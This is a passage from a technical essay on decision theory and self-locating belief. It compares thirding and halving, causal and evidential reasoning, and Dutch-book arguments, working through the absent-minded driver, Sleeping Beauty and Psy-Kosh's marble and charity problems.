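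The slope at an information set equals the advantage on one visit multiplied by the average number of visits. If the agent reaches the set only once in a million trips, the slope can be almost flat even when the agent makes a large mistake there. A policy that is very nearly stable when judged from the start may therefore look badly wrong to the agent who arrives. This is why Tewolde and colleagues place the search for action-optimal policies in CLS only for trees where one can easily compute a minimum for the number of visits to any information set that the policy reaches at all. The driver's tree meets this condition because every trip passes through the first intersection.

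## Letting one choice stand for every instance after updating

A driver who considers changing only the present move can get stuck with a poor policy, because some improvements require a change at both intersections. An evidential driver avoids this because he is sure that he acts the same way at intersections he can't tell apart. When he considers a value of p, he supposes that it applies both at this intersection and at the other one, whether that one is ahead or behind. Without a coin, he compares always continuing, worth 1, with always exiting, worth 0, and continues as planned, whereas a causal driver without a coin has no stable policy.

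With a coin, the answer depends on the belief rule. Under thirding, the driver is at the first intersection with probability 1/(1 + p), and this now changes with the p he is considering. The trip is worth 4p − 3p² from the first intersection and 4 − 3p from the second, so he maximises

[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

The slope is zero when 3p² + 6p − 4 = 0, which gives p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. On the road this policy seems to be worth 1.67, compared with 1.6 for the plan of p = 2/3, but in the bar it is worth 1.275, compared with 1.333.

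The driver's belief about his location now changes with p, whereas it was held fixed in the calculation that led him from 2/3 to 1/3. He therefore arrives at 0.53 whatever policy he was following before. Once the evidential thirder adopts this policy, he has no reason to change it, but its expected payoff is about 4% below the best he could have had.

### Counting a trip twice

The numerator, 8p − 6p², is twice the ex ante payoff because thirding counts every trip with a nonzero payoff twice, once at each intersection. It counts trips that end at the first exit only once, which makes exiting look safer than it is.

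Over a thousand trips, a driver who continues with probability 2/3 earns about 1,333 and reaches about 1,667 intersections. The evidential thirder, who continues with probability 0.53, earns about 1,275 and reaches about 1,528. He earns 58 less and reaches 139 fewer intersections, which raises his average per intersection. That higher average doesn't benefit him, because he is paid per trip and reaching more intersections doesn't reduce his pay.

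A causal thirder also counts visits, but credits each visit only with the effect of the move made there, so the effects add up correctly. An evidential thirder credits each visit with the effect of both moves, so counting both visits counts each effect twice.

Conitzer reports a simpler example of the same mistake. Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and presses Left or Right each time. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 per waking if it landed tails. Always pressing Left averages 2.5, and always pressing Right averages 2. An evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she presses Right. She has counted the second waking twice, once in raising her probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and again in doubling the payoff.

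### Halving with whole trips

A halver avoids the extra count because he gives the destinations the same probabilities on the road as in the bar. If he also attaches the payoffs to complete trips, the value of p is again 4p − 3p², and the best choice is p = 2/3.

Tewolde and colleagues' definition of EDT with halving lets one choice stand for every instance in any tree, using each history's probability under the new policy. The agent's choice at an information set can't affect whether the agent reaches the set at all, so dividing by the probability of reaching it doesn't change the ranking of the options. Thirding divides by the average number of visits instead, and a driver who exits more often lowers that number, which makes his policy look better.

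A halver can still go wrong by working out the future separately at each intersection. He would weight 4p − 3p² by 1 − p/2 and 4 − 3p by p/2, and so maximise

6p − 6.5p² + 1.5p³

The maximum is at p = (13 − √61)/9, about 0.58. The mistake is using the coin's odds at the first intersection instead of the odds that halving implies there.

| Beliefs | What the driver varies | Resulting p | Ex ante payoff |
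|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | This move only | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Halving | This move only | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| Thirding | Both moves | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Halving, whole trips | Both moves | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Halving, future recomputed | Both moves | 0.577 | 1.309 |

### The pairing thesis

The two combinations that reach 2/3 are thirding with CDT and halving with EDT. In "Putting a Value on Beauty", a chapter of *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) argued that this pattern does not depend on the driver's particular payoffs. The argument concerns bets that someone like Beauty faces every time she wakes.

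Let P(W) be the probability that Beauty gives to a complete history W when she ignores the question of where in it she is. Let N(W) be the number of times she wakes in W, and X(W) what the bet pays her, counting losses as negative, each time she accepts it there. Briggs says that she bets at *thirder odds* if she accepts exactly when

Σ P(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0

A causal thirder bets at these odds because her credences already weight each world W by N(W), the number of wakings in it. An evidential halver bets at the same odds because she expects to accept the bet at all N(W) wakings and so multiplies the payoff by N(W). A causal halver leaves this factor out, and an evidential thirder counts it twice.

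| Beliefs | Decision theory | Weight on a history, relative to P(W) | Heads to tails, for Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | Causal | N | 1 : 2 |
| Halving | Evidential | N | 1 : 2 |
| Halving | Causal | 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Thirding | Evidential | N² | 1 : 4 |

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Briggs proves that someone who bets at thirder odds is not open to a Dutch book if her probabilities P(W) are coherent and she updates them by ordinary conditioning. The proof compares her with an imaginary bettor who bets once per history. Accepting a bet N times is like accepting it once for N times the stake, and Paul Teller's 1973 work already covered people who bet once.

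Oesterheld and Conitzer went beyond bets in a 2022 paper on whether choices made inside a game of imperfect recall can be reasonable from the outside. Tewolde and colleagues restate and reprove their results. The two pairings approve exactly the same policies in games without absentmindedness, but the evidential halver's test is stricter in games with it.

Briggs's theorem does not rank evidential halvers against causal thirders, but the absent-minded driver problem favors the evidential halver. In Briggs's bets, the gains from different visits add up, so an agent can evaluate each visit separately without missing anything, but the driver's gain depends on what he does at both intersections together. If exiting at the first intersection pays 1, exiting at the second pays 0 and continuing past both pays 2, an evidential halver always continues, while a causal thirder can get stuck on always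 exiting.

### What the bookmaker may offer

A bookmaker who knows more than the bettor can take money from anyone, so Briggs requires that Beauty would still accept the bets if she knew exactly how the bookmaker would offer them. This rule excludes a supposed Dutch book against thirders in which the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Monday. If Beauty knew the scheme, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, and she would refuse. If the bookmaker also offered the bet on Tuesday, she would make a profit when the coin landed tails.

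In *Beauty and the Bets*, Hitchcock (2004) argued for thirding in a way that respects the rule. His bookmaker goes to sleep when Beauty does, wakes on the same schedule and loses the same memories, so he has to offer the same bet at every waking. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking she takes one that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. After heads she has lost $15 and won $10, and after tails she has won $15 and lost $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way.

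A causal halver thinks each bet is exactly fair, so she will take them all for a few cents extra. An evidential halver refuses the waking bet because she expects to lose $20 on tails and win only $10 on heads.

Briggs applied the same method to evidential thirders. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and the waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Together they again lose $5 whichever way the coin lands. An evidential thirder counts the $5 win at both tails wakings, so she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0 and would accept it for a few cents more. A causal thirder values it at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 5, a loss of $3.33, and refuses.

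It is unclear how much this proves about beliefs. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* concludes only that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halvers. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halving by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty's situation. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* denies that losing money on such bets makes a halver irrational.

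### When the instances can be told apart

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes, but in a version Michael Titelbaum had described, she sees a red piece of paper on one day and a blue one on the other, and a second coin decides the order. If she sees red, three equally likely histories remain: heads with red on Monday, tails with red on Monday, and tails with red on Tuesday. On the usual version of halving, her probability of heads therefore drops to 1/3, as it would have if she had seen blue. Briggs counts this sensitivity to an irrelevant colour against halving.

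Letting one choice stand for every instance is also dangerous for an evidential halver. If she takes what she does on seeing red as a sign of what she does on seeing blue, she doubles the payoff after tails. She now has a thirder's beliefs as well, and the combination means she will lose on Briggs's own pair of bets.

Some halvers deny that the paper should move Beauty to 1/3. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) avoids this dispute with a case in which halvers and thirders agree. Beauty wakes on both days. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay $20 for a ticket worth $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket worth $33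 if the two rooms have opposite colours.

| Net gain from each bet | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Monday | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Tuesday | No bet | 9 | 9 | No bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Everybody accepts the first ticket, which is worth $21 on average. When Beauty wakes in a white room, three histories remain, each with probability 1/3, and in two of them the rooms are opposite colors. A causal Beauty values the second ticket at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24, a loss of $2, and refuses it. An evidential Beauty reasons that if she buys in the white room, she also buys in the black one. She therefore counts the $9 gain twice and values the ticket at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24, a gain of $4. She accepts it, and the two tickets together lose her $2 in every history.

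A biased sample of black rooms misleads her. Being in a white room rules out the history in which the rooms are black and then grey, the only one in which buying in a black room costs her money. Conitzer imagines a causal thirder explaining that, in the original problem, an evidential halver makes two mistakes that cancel out. She counts an action's effects several times, and she gives too little probability to histories with several wakings. Here her probabilities don't contain that mistake, so nothing offsets the overcounting.

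The bookmaker only needs to know the colour of the room, which Beauty knows too. He can sleep and forget as she does, and she will still accept his bets if he announces his whole strategy on Sunday.

An evidential Beauty could refuse to draw conclusions about black rooms from what she does in white ones, and she would then decline the second ticket. Tewolde and colleagues' definition includes this restriction, because a departure from the policy applies only within one information set. Conitzer finds this response unattractive. Someone who sees a person being kind to whoever stands on their left will expect them to be kind to people on their right too. One could also stipulate that a brain scan has shown that colour plays no part in Beauty's decisions. The Dutch book works even if the two choices don't always match. If they agree with probability r, accepting the ticket is better by 12r −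 8 dollars, which is positive for any r above 2/3.

This seems to limit the pairing thesis. Halving repairs EDT only when the instances whose choices are correlated are the same ones the agent can't tell apart. The driver's two intersections meet that condition, but Wei Dai's numbered copies do not.

### A Dutch book for causal thirders

*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin 2020) challenges the other good pairing with a Dutch book against causal thirders in a generalised version of Beauty's problem. Combined with Briggs's book, which applies to evidential thirders, it covers thirders of both kinds, and Korzukhin presents this as a purely decision-theoretic argument for halving. Combined with Hitchcock's, which applies to causal halfers, it covers both kinds of causal decision theorist and so counts against CDT.

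Conitzer's result for additive problems rules out many Dutch books against causal thirders. It applies if Beauty knows from the start which bets she will face, accepting a bet doesn't affect her later wakings or the outcome of any other bet, and she is offered the same bet at wakings she can't tell apart. Refusing every bet would cost her nothing, so someone who maximises her ex ante payoff can't end up with a certain loss. A Dutch book against her must therefore violate at least one of these conditions.

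If the bets can affect one another, a bookmaker needs no private knowledge to make a causal Beauty lose money. Conitzer's game with three wakings pays $200 for never pressing Right. If we subtract that $200 from every payoff, pressing Right amounts to accepting a bet. A causal Beauty accepts all three times, for the same reason as before, and now loses $100, while an evidential Beauty never accepts.

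Korzukhin blames CDT for letting a decision depend on the value of outcomes that the agent knows are impossible. This diagnosis fits this game well, since the $100 that tempts Beauty is the prize for accepting exactly once, and she knows that she will accept every time or never. It also fits the driver without a coin. He exits in order to get home, but getting home requires him to continue once and exit once, which he knows he can't do. But halvers and thirders have the same beliefs in the game with three wakings, so the loss there isn't evidence against thirding.

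Between them, Hitchcock, Briggs, Conitzer and Korzukhin give a Dutch book against each of the four combinations. None of these books works against someone who carries out the plan that was best on Sunday, because refusing every bet was one of the available plans.

### The case for 0.53

Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, accept that 2/3 is the best plan in the bar but deny that the driver should follow it on the road. They object that "this is the first intersection" and "this is the second" are usually treated as states of the world. A driver who reaches the second intersection has also been at the first, so in the bar the two are not alternatives. Their probabilities also depend on what the driver does. Milano and Perea offer two ways to rebuild the problem.

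In their first scenario, the driver is uncertain about his own lapses. He may be absentminded at neither exit, at the first only, at the second only, or at both. At an exit where he is absentminded he drives straight on, whatever he intended, and forgets the exit. These four states exclude one another, and his choice doesn't affect them. Continuing always leads to the motel, worth 1. An intention to leave gets him home only if he is absentminded at the first exit alone, and takes him to the motel if he is absentminded at both. Leaving is therefore better if

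4 × P(first only) + P(both) > 1

When the driver notices an exit, he rules out the state in which he is absentminded at both exits. His two options lead to the same place in that state, so ruling it out can't change which option is better, and his plan and action agree. This makes the problem fit Savage's theory, but it also changes the problem, because the original driver sees every exit and chooses at each one.

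Their second scenario keeps the original story and leads to 0.53. It has six states, one for each combination of the three destinations with two periods of time. In the second period, a driver who took the first exit is already on the bad road. Milano and Perea make the two periods equally likely within each trip. Seeing an exit then rules out one state, in which the trip ends in the disastrous area and it is already the second period. That state had probability (1 − p)/2, so (1 + p)/2 remains. Conditioning in the ordinary way gives

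- disastrous area: (1 − p)/(1 + p)
- home: 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p)
- motel: 2p²/(1 + p)

These are the thirder's probabilities, and the expected payoff is again (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). The driver could instead use imaging, which moves all the probability of the excluded state to the other state with the same destination. This would reproduce halving and give p = 2/3. Milano and Perea reject imaging because they think it exposes the driver to a *Dutch strategy*, a Dutch book whose bets come at different times.

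Their bookmaker offers one bet in the bar and another at every exit, on whether the driver will end up somewhere safe, meaning home or the motel. After a safe trip the second bet has paid out twice. Let s be the probability of safety in the bar and t its probability on the road. Milano and Perea prove that no such pair of bets can guarantee a loss if and only if

t/(1 − t) = 2s/(1 − s)

The proof is sound, but the condition holds for a thirder at any p. A driver who expects to follow p = 2/3 has s = 2/3 in the bar and t = 4/5 on the road, so the odds double from 2 : 1 to 4 : 1 as required. Carrying out the best plan therefore doesn't expose him to these bets, although Milano and Perea say that committing to it would.

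A driver risks a sure loss if he bets in the bar as if he will continue with probability 2/3 and then switches to 0.53 on the road. To use invented numbers, he accepts a bet in the bar that wins $19 if he ends up safe, meaning he gets past the first exit, and loses $24 if he doesn't. At each intersection he puts his probability of safety at 0.69, so he also accepts a bet that loses $10 if he ends up safe and wins $23 otherwise. If he ends up safe, he has reached both intersections and lost the second bet twice, so he is $1 down overall. If he takes the first exit, he has won it only once and is again $1 down. Had he kept to 2/3, he would have refused the second bet.

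The theorem also relies on a causal view of betting. Milano and Perea let the driver evaluate only the bet in front of him, since he has no immediate control over the other. Yet when he chooses p, they have him suppose that it applies at both exits, and they criticise Aumann, Hart and Perry for holding the other choice fixed. If the driver also supposed that his betting choice applied at both exits, he would be an evidential thirder, and a version of Briggs's Dutch book would work against him. If he instead held his choice at the other exit fixed when choosing p, he would have no reason to depart from 2/3.

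Milano and Perea's case for 0.53 therefore rests more on a view about which beliefs should guide a choice than on the bets. On the usual account, the driver learns nothing at an exit, because he always knew that he would reach one. They reply that he learns he is not already on the bad road, and that a rational person acts on the evidence available at the time. In their view, the driver should pick 2/3 if he must fix his policy in the bar, and 0.53 if he is free to choose on the road. They see no inconsistency in this, because his evidence changes in between.

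An ordinary planner who expects to become better informed should defer now to those later beliefs. Milano and Perea argue that the driver can't, because "later" could mean either exit and he won't know which one he has reached. By their standard, he can't rationally commit to either policy in advance. He would regret committing to 2/3 once he reached an exit, while 0.53 looks worse from the bar.

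However, the driver's regret at the exit would be misplaced. He would be comparing 1.6 with 1.67, and both figures count a trip through two intersections twice. The problem's payoffs are per trip, and nothing he learns on the road means he would earn more per trip with a probability of 0.53.

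## Psy-Kosh's problem: the same conflict with ordinary evidence

An absentminded driver's plan may conflict with his second thoughts because he has unusual beliefs about where he is. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, drew a similar lesson from a dilemma about copies. A binary digit of pi that the agent doesn't know serves as a fair coin. After heads, 18 copies of the agent wake up in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. After tails, the numbers are reversed. A copy that wakes up in a green room gives heads a probability of 90%.

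The copies in green rooms then hear about a bet. If they all accept it, every copy in a green room gains $1 and every copy in a red room loses $3. The group gains $12 after heads and loses $52 after tails. An agent that cares about all its copies equally values the bet at −$20 before it sees its room, but at 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60 after it sees that the room is green.

Yudkowsky at first suspected that the agent was counting its copies' winnings twice. To test this, he replaced the money with paperclips and the agent with one that cares only about how many paperclips exist. If every copy in a green room accepts, one new paperclip appears after heads, and three disappear after tails. If they disagree, five disappear. The bet is now worth

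- beforehand: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1
- in a green room: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6

The conflict remains, although the number of copies no longer affects the stakes. Yudkowsky took this to show that an agent able to rewrite itself would stop updating on *anthropic evidence*, meaning evidence about its own existence or situation as an observer. He was uneasy about that conclusion because an agent that ignores such evidence seems to have no grounds for denying that it is a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed briefly by random fluctuations.

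Psy-Kosh replied by removing the copies. Twenty people agree on a strategy, and then each draws a marble from a bucket without showing it to the others. A coin flip has determined whether the bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse. Everyone with a green marble has to answer, and the bet goes ahead only if they all accept. The numbers are the same as before, but a green marble is ordinary evidence, and Yudkowsky agreed that whoever draws one should be 90% sure the bucket is mostly green. If the dilemma counts against updating on the colour of one's room, it also counts against updating on the colour of a marble. Psy-Kosh accepted neither conclusion, arguing that 90% is the right belief and that the right choice only looks like the choice of someone who hasn't updated.

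### Ten people and a charity

In Slepnev's version for ten people, with one decider after heads and nine after tails, the charity receives:

| Deciders' answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| Mixed | Impossible | $0 |

If the ten agree beforehand to say "yea", the charity can expect 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550. If they agree to say "nay", it gets $700 for sure. So they should agree on "nay".

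Then one of them, Alice, learns that she is a decider. She was nine times as likely to be one after tails as after heads, so she is now 90% sure of tails. She calculates that "yea" is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, which is more than the $700 for "nay". Slepnev asked which answer is right, and did not accept "UDT or consistency requires 'nay'" as a sufficient answer. Anyone who favoured "nay" also had to find the error in the argument for "yea".

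It helps to list the four situations that Alice could have been in, and compare a policy of "yea" for all deciders with a policy of "nay":

| Coin | Alice's role | Probability | Gain from "yea" | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Decider | 0.45 | +$300 | +$135 |
| Heads | Decider | 0.05 | −$600 | −$30 |
| Tails | Not a decider | 0.05 | +$300 | +$15 |
| Heads | Not a decider | 0.45 | −$600 | −$270 |

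The four rows add up to −$150, the difference between 550 and 700. When Alice learns that she is a decider, only the top two rows remain. They add up to +$105, and dividing by their total probability of 0.5 gives +$210, the difference between 910 and 700.

If Alice had learned that she was not a decider, she would have been 90% sure of heads and valued a policy of "yea" at only $190. Before she learns her role, she is equally likely to be a decider or not, and the average of $910 and $190 is $550. So there is nothing wrong with her updating. In every game, nine of the ten people get evidence that favors the side the coin landed on. But after heads, the one person whom the evidence misleads is the only decider.

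### What the 910 assumes

Alice controls only her own answer, so what "yea" is worth depends on what she expects from any other deciders.

| What any other deciders say | Value of "yea" | Value of "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| "Nay" | $10 | $700 |
| "Yea" | $910 | $70 |
| The same as Alice | $910 | $700 |

If the others say "nay", Alice's "yea" earns money only when the coin lands heads and she is the sole decider, for an expected 0.1 × 100 = $10. If they say "yea", her "nay" also earns money only after heads, for an expected 0.1 × 700 = $70. Both unanimous answers are stable, because anyone who expects the others to keep to the agreement has good reason to keep to it too. The $910 assumes that the others say "yea" and the $700 that they say "nay", so Alice can choose between those amounts only if her answer changes everyone else's.

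A randomized policy can also be stable. If each of the others independently says "yea" with probability q, "yea" is worth 10 + 900q⁸ to Alice and "nay" is worth 70 + 630(1 − q)⁸. These are equal at q ≈ 0.713. If all ten use that probability, the charity receives about $160 on average, the lowest average that any policy shared by all ten can give.

An evidential decider doesn't need to be sure that the others will match her to prefer "yea". Suppose that after tails, the other eight all give her answer with probability r, whichever answer it is. Then "yea" is worth 10 + 900r and "nay" is worth 70 + 630r, so she prefers "yea" whenever r is above 2/9.

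Even with perfect matching, the $910, like the driver's 8/5 on the road, is an average over deciders rather than over games. A hundred typical games have 450 deciders after tails and 50 after heads. If they all say "yea" and each reports the donation from their game, the reports add up to $455,000, or $910 per decider. The charity receives only $55,000, because nine people report each $1,000 donation.

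### Why halving stops helping

Halving prevented this overcounting for the evidential driver, but it doesn't help Alice. Unlike Beauty, who was certain to wake up, Alice had only an even chance of becoming a decider, so she learns something when she becomes one. She is a decider at most once in any history, so halving and thirding both give tails a probability of 90%. If she also treats her answer as settling everyone else's, she says "yea" under either rule. As in Conitzer's example of the white and black rooms, the correlated choices belong to different information sets, since Alice can tell that she isn't Bob.

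Halving does help if "the deciders" count as a single agent that acts through whichever people the coin selects. This agent was certain to be called on, once after heads and nine times after tails, so it is in Beauty's position but with more wakings. A halver in that position still gives tails a probability of 1/2, values "yea" at $550, and says "nay".

An outsider who makes the decision for the whole group could receive either kind of evidence. Suppose the outsider picks a door in advance and opens it. If the person behind it is a decider, the outsider should say "yea", which is then worth $910, and otherwise "nay". This plan averages $805, so the evidence is worth having. But if a host who knows everyone's role leads the outsider to a decider, the outsider has learned nothing and should say "nay". Alice's evidence is like what the outsider finds behind a door picked in advance, but only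 deciders are asked in the game, just as the host leads the outsider only to a decider.

### Sharing the responsibility

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each member of a group should take only a share of the responsibility for what the group does. In the paperclip dilemma, a copy would be responsible for 1/18 of the gain after heads and 1/2 of the loss after tails. It would then value the bet at 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 and refuse it. In Slepnev's version, a decider's share is 1/9 after tails and the whole donation after heads:

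- "yea": 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110
- "nay": 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140

The ratio of 110 to 140 equals that of 550 to 700. Learning that you are a decider makes tails nine times as likely as heads, but dividing the tails donation among nine deciders makes it count for a ninth as much, so the two factors cancel.

Sharing works here, where halving failed, because it counts everyone who takes part in the joint decision, whether or not Alice could mistake herself for them. If each "yea" added a fixed sum to the donation whatever the others said, a decider's share of the total would equal the effect of her own answer, and an ordinary causal calculation would give the same result. Under a unanimity rule, her share and her effect differ. If the other eight are going to say "yea", a "nay" from Alice after tails costs the charity the full $1,000, so she should say "yea". A calculation using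 shares would still favor "nay". The shares rank the options correctly when everyone decides alike, but they don't describe what Alice can bring about.

A small change to the rules makes sharing unnecessary. Suppose the organiser draws one decider at random and acts on that person's answer alone. This doesn't change what the charity gets from any unanimous policy. But if Alice is a decider, her answer now counts one time in nine after tails and every time after heads. Given that her answer counts, her odds of 9 to 1 in favour of tails are multiplied by 1/9 and become even. "Yea" is then worth $550 on average and "nay" $700. A causal decider therefore says "nay" whatever she expects from the others, and "yea" is no longer stable.

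Letting only one answer count removes the bad equilibrium, but it doesn't stop the overcounting by an evidential decider who is sure that everyone answers alike. She treats her answer as evidence of what the charity will get even when the organiser draws somebody else, so she still compares 910 with 700.

### When one vote decides

Voting theorists use the same idea when they study *pivotal* voters, whose single vote would change the result. Suppose three jurors can convict only if they all agree, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and the other two jurors vote as their clues suggest. A juror whose own clue points to innocence can affect the verdict only if both others vote to convict. In that case, two of the three clues point to guilt, so guilt is 70% likely. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998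 that this reasoning can lead a jury that must be unanimous to convict innocent people more often than one that decides by majority.

Psy-Kosh's marble game, without a penalty for disagreement, is also a vote under a unanimity rule. Radford Neal (2023), in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, analyses it by holding the other players' behaviour fixed. If each of them accepts the bet with probability p after drawing green, then for someone who holds a green marble, accepting is worth

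0.9 × 12 × p¹⁷ − 0.1 × 52 × p = 10.8p¹⁷ − 5.2p

Refusing cancels the bet and is worth 0. If everyone has agreed to refuse, p is 0 and accepting is also worth 0, so nobody has a reason to depart from the plan. Accepting is better only if p is above about 0.955. Neal concludes that ordinary probability and decision theory handle the game without inconsistency, and that the argument for accepting was a mistake.

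At p = 1/2, for example, 17 other people are far less likely to all accept than one other person is to accept. So if a player's acceptance matters, the mostly red bucket is about 7,300 times as likely as the mostly green one, even though the player has a green marble.

The parallel with juries is only partial. A juror learns from being pivotal because the other votes reflect other people's clues. In the marble game, all the voters hold the same clue, and being pivotal is informative only because the number of voters differs between the two buckets. If everyone else is certain to accept, a player learns nothing from being pivotal, so the probability stays at 90% and the player should accept. In Slepnev's version, too, once a group has settled on "yea", conditioning on being pivotal gives no member a reason to switch.

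Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that when voters all want the same thing, any plan that maximises their common expected payoff is an equilibrium. This guarantees that "nay" is stable in Psy-Kosh's problem.

### One acceptance is enough

Neal's defence of the plan depends on each player having a veto. Ape in the coat (2023), whose *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* had prompted Neal's post, asked in a comment what would happen if a single acceptance were enough to start the bet. If everyone else refuses, a player with a green marble can then start the bet alone, and at a probability of 90% it is worth $5.60. Unanimous refusal is therefore no longer stable. Unanimous acceptance is stable, because nobody can stop the bet alone, and a group that settles on it loses $20 per game on average.

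Another commenter on Neal's post pointed out that randomising gets round this. If everyone with a green marble accepts with a small probability, at least one acceptance is much more likely with 18 green marbles than with 2. The best probability is about 4.5%. The bet then goes ahead 56% of the time with the mostly green bucket and 9% of the time with the mostly red one, for an average gain of $1.09. At that probability, each player is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so the plan is stable.

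Neal gives a similar example that keeps the veto but reverses the payoffs, so the group gains $3 for each red marble and loses $1 for each green one. If everyone with a green marble accepts, the group gains $20 on average. If they each accept with probability 0.9553, the average rises to $21.09, because when 18 people have green marbles and ought to refuse, at least one of them is fairly likely to do so. Neal uses this to argue against the assumption that people with the same evidence always act alike. He also says he is somewhat disappointed that the theory permits the best plan but doesn't require it, since a player who expects the others to follow the plan is indifferent between accepting and refusing.

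In Slepnev's version, the charity gets nothing if the deciders disagree. No plan then has an expected donation above $700, even if the ten people randomise or agree in advance to give different answers.

### One probability or two

Ape in the coat argues that someone who holds a green marble should use two probabilities. The mostly green bucket has a probability of 90% given "I see green", but 50% given "somebody sees green", which was bound to be true. The group's bet depends on whoever sees green, so the 50% applies to it. To show that the 90% still has a use, Ape in the coat adds a private bet in which each player guesses the bucket, winning $10 if right and losing $10 if wrong. Someone with a green marble should bet privately on the mostly green bucket while refusing the group's bet.

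This pair of choices is right if the others are also refusing. But 50% isn't always the right number to use for the group's bet. Suppose a player knows that all the others will accept. Neal works out that the group then loses $20 per game on average if this player always accepts too, and $22.80 if the player always refuses. The player can refuse only after drawing a green marble, which is nine times as likely when the bet is good for the group as when it is bad. So the player should accept, which is also the answer you get by using 90%. Ape in the coat agrees, arguing that the player has become the only decider. Which number to use therefore depends on how many people's answers the choice is supposed to settle, which is more a question about decisions than about probability.

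dadadarren (2024), in *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox*, objects that choosing a probability to suit the bet gets things backwards. dadadarren also keeps both numbers but assigns them to different points of view. The plan made before the game is a coordination strategy. It prescribes everyone's action and contains no "I", so it uses 50%. A player who chooses personally uses 90% and treats the other players' actions as given. The paradox, on this account, starts with the plan, switches to the personal probability, and then turns the result back into a plan by assuming that everyone will follow suit.

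To make the two easier to tell apart, dadadarren imagines that only the people with red marbles share the group's gains and losses. Someone who draws a green marble then has no personal stake in the answer, but the agreed plan is still to refuse. Players who expect many more games would want everyone to follow it.

That fairly describes how the argument for accepting goes wrong, but it is less helpful to the people in Slepnev's version, who want the same thing before and after they learn their roles. dadadarren agrees that if players choose personally and each expects the others to accept, they can all predict one another correctly, all choose correctly, and all end up worse off than under the plan. Committing to the plan avoids this, but dadadarren doesn't explain why a decider who cares only about the charity should reason as a party to the plan rather than as an individual.

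### Agreeing to be linked

Stuart Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory*, set out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), is meant to avoid arguments about which probability is correct. It is based on links between decisions. A *linking* is a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents could make, such as "we will both choose the same". It is *self-confirming* if both agents, believing it, make choices that make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma between two similar agents, believing that they will choose the same leads both to cooperate, so that linking is self-confirming. The linking "we will choose differently" is not, because agents who believe it both defect.

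An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to the possible worlds.

In Psy-Kosh's problem, the natural linking is "all deciders give the same answer". Deciders who use an outsider's equal probabilities for heads and tails compare $550 for "yea" with $700 for "nay". They all say "nay", which confirms the linking. But if they adopted the same linking and used 90% for tails, they would all say "yea", which would also confirm it. So the linking alone doesn't produce the right answer, and the theory also needs the outsider's probabilities.

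Armstrong defends those probabilities by appealing to consistency over time. Before the experiment, Beauty would want to commit her later selves to the best policy, and under the theory they act as if she had. The ten people who meet before the coin toss can reason the same way. However, Armstrong describes the outsider's probabilities as those of someone who doesn't exist in any of the worlds, or who doesn't update on existing, whereas Alice gets her 90% from learning her role. To give "nay", the theory must therefore set aside ordinary evidence as well, at least when Alice learns from it only that she is one of the people whose choices are linked.

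The definition also doesn't specify which linking to adopt when there are several. "All deciders say yea" is self-confirming too, since deciders who believe it will say "yea". Under the theory, agents should presumably look for the best linking available, which again means comparing whole policies from the outside.

Armstrong's most useful contribution here may be to consider what the agents value. He imagines that at every waking, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. She should pay up to £2/3 if she cares about her total gain over all wakings, but only up to £1/2 if she cares about her average gain per waking. Both limits follow from a probability of 1/2 for tails, although £2/3 looks like a thirder's price.

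Changing what the ten people value can likewise make "yea" correct. Suppose each person values a donation only if they were a decider. Beforehand, each one values a policy of "yea" at 0.45 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 100 = 455, and a policy of "nay" at 0.5 × 700 = 350. They should then plan to say "yea", and their later choice will agree with the plan. Comparing 910 with 700 is right for people with these preferences, but Slepnev's ten people care about the charity whether or not they get to decide.

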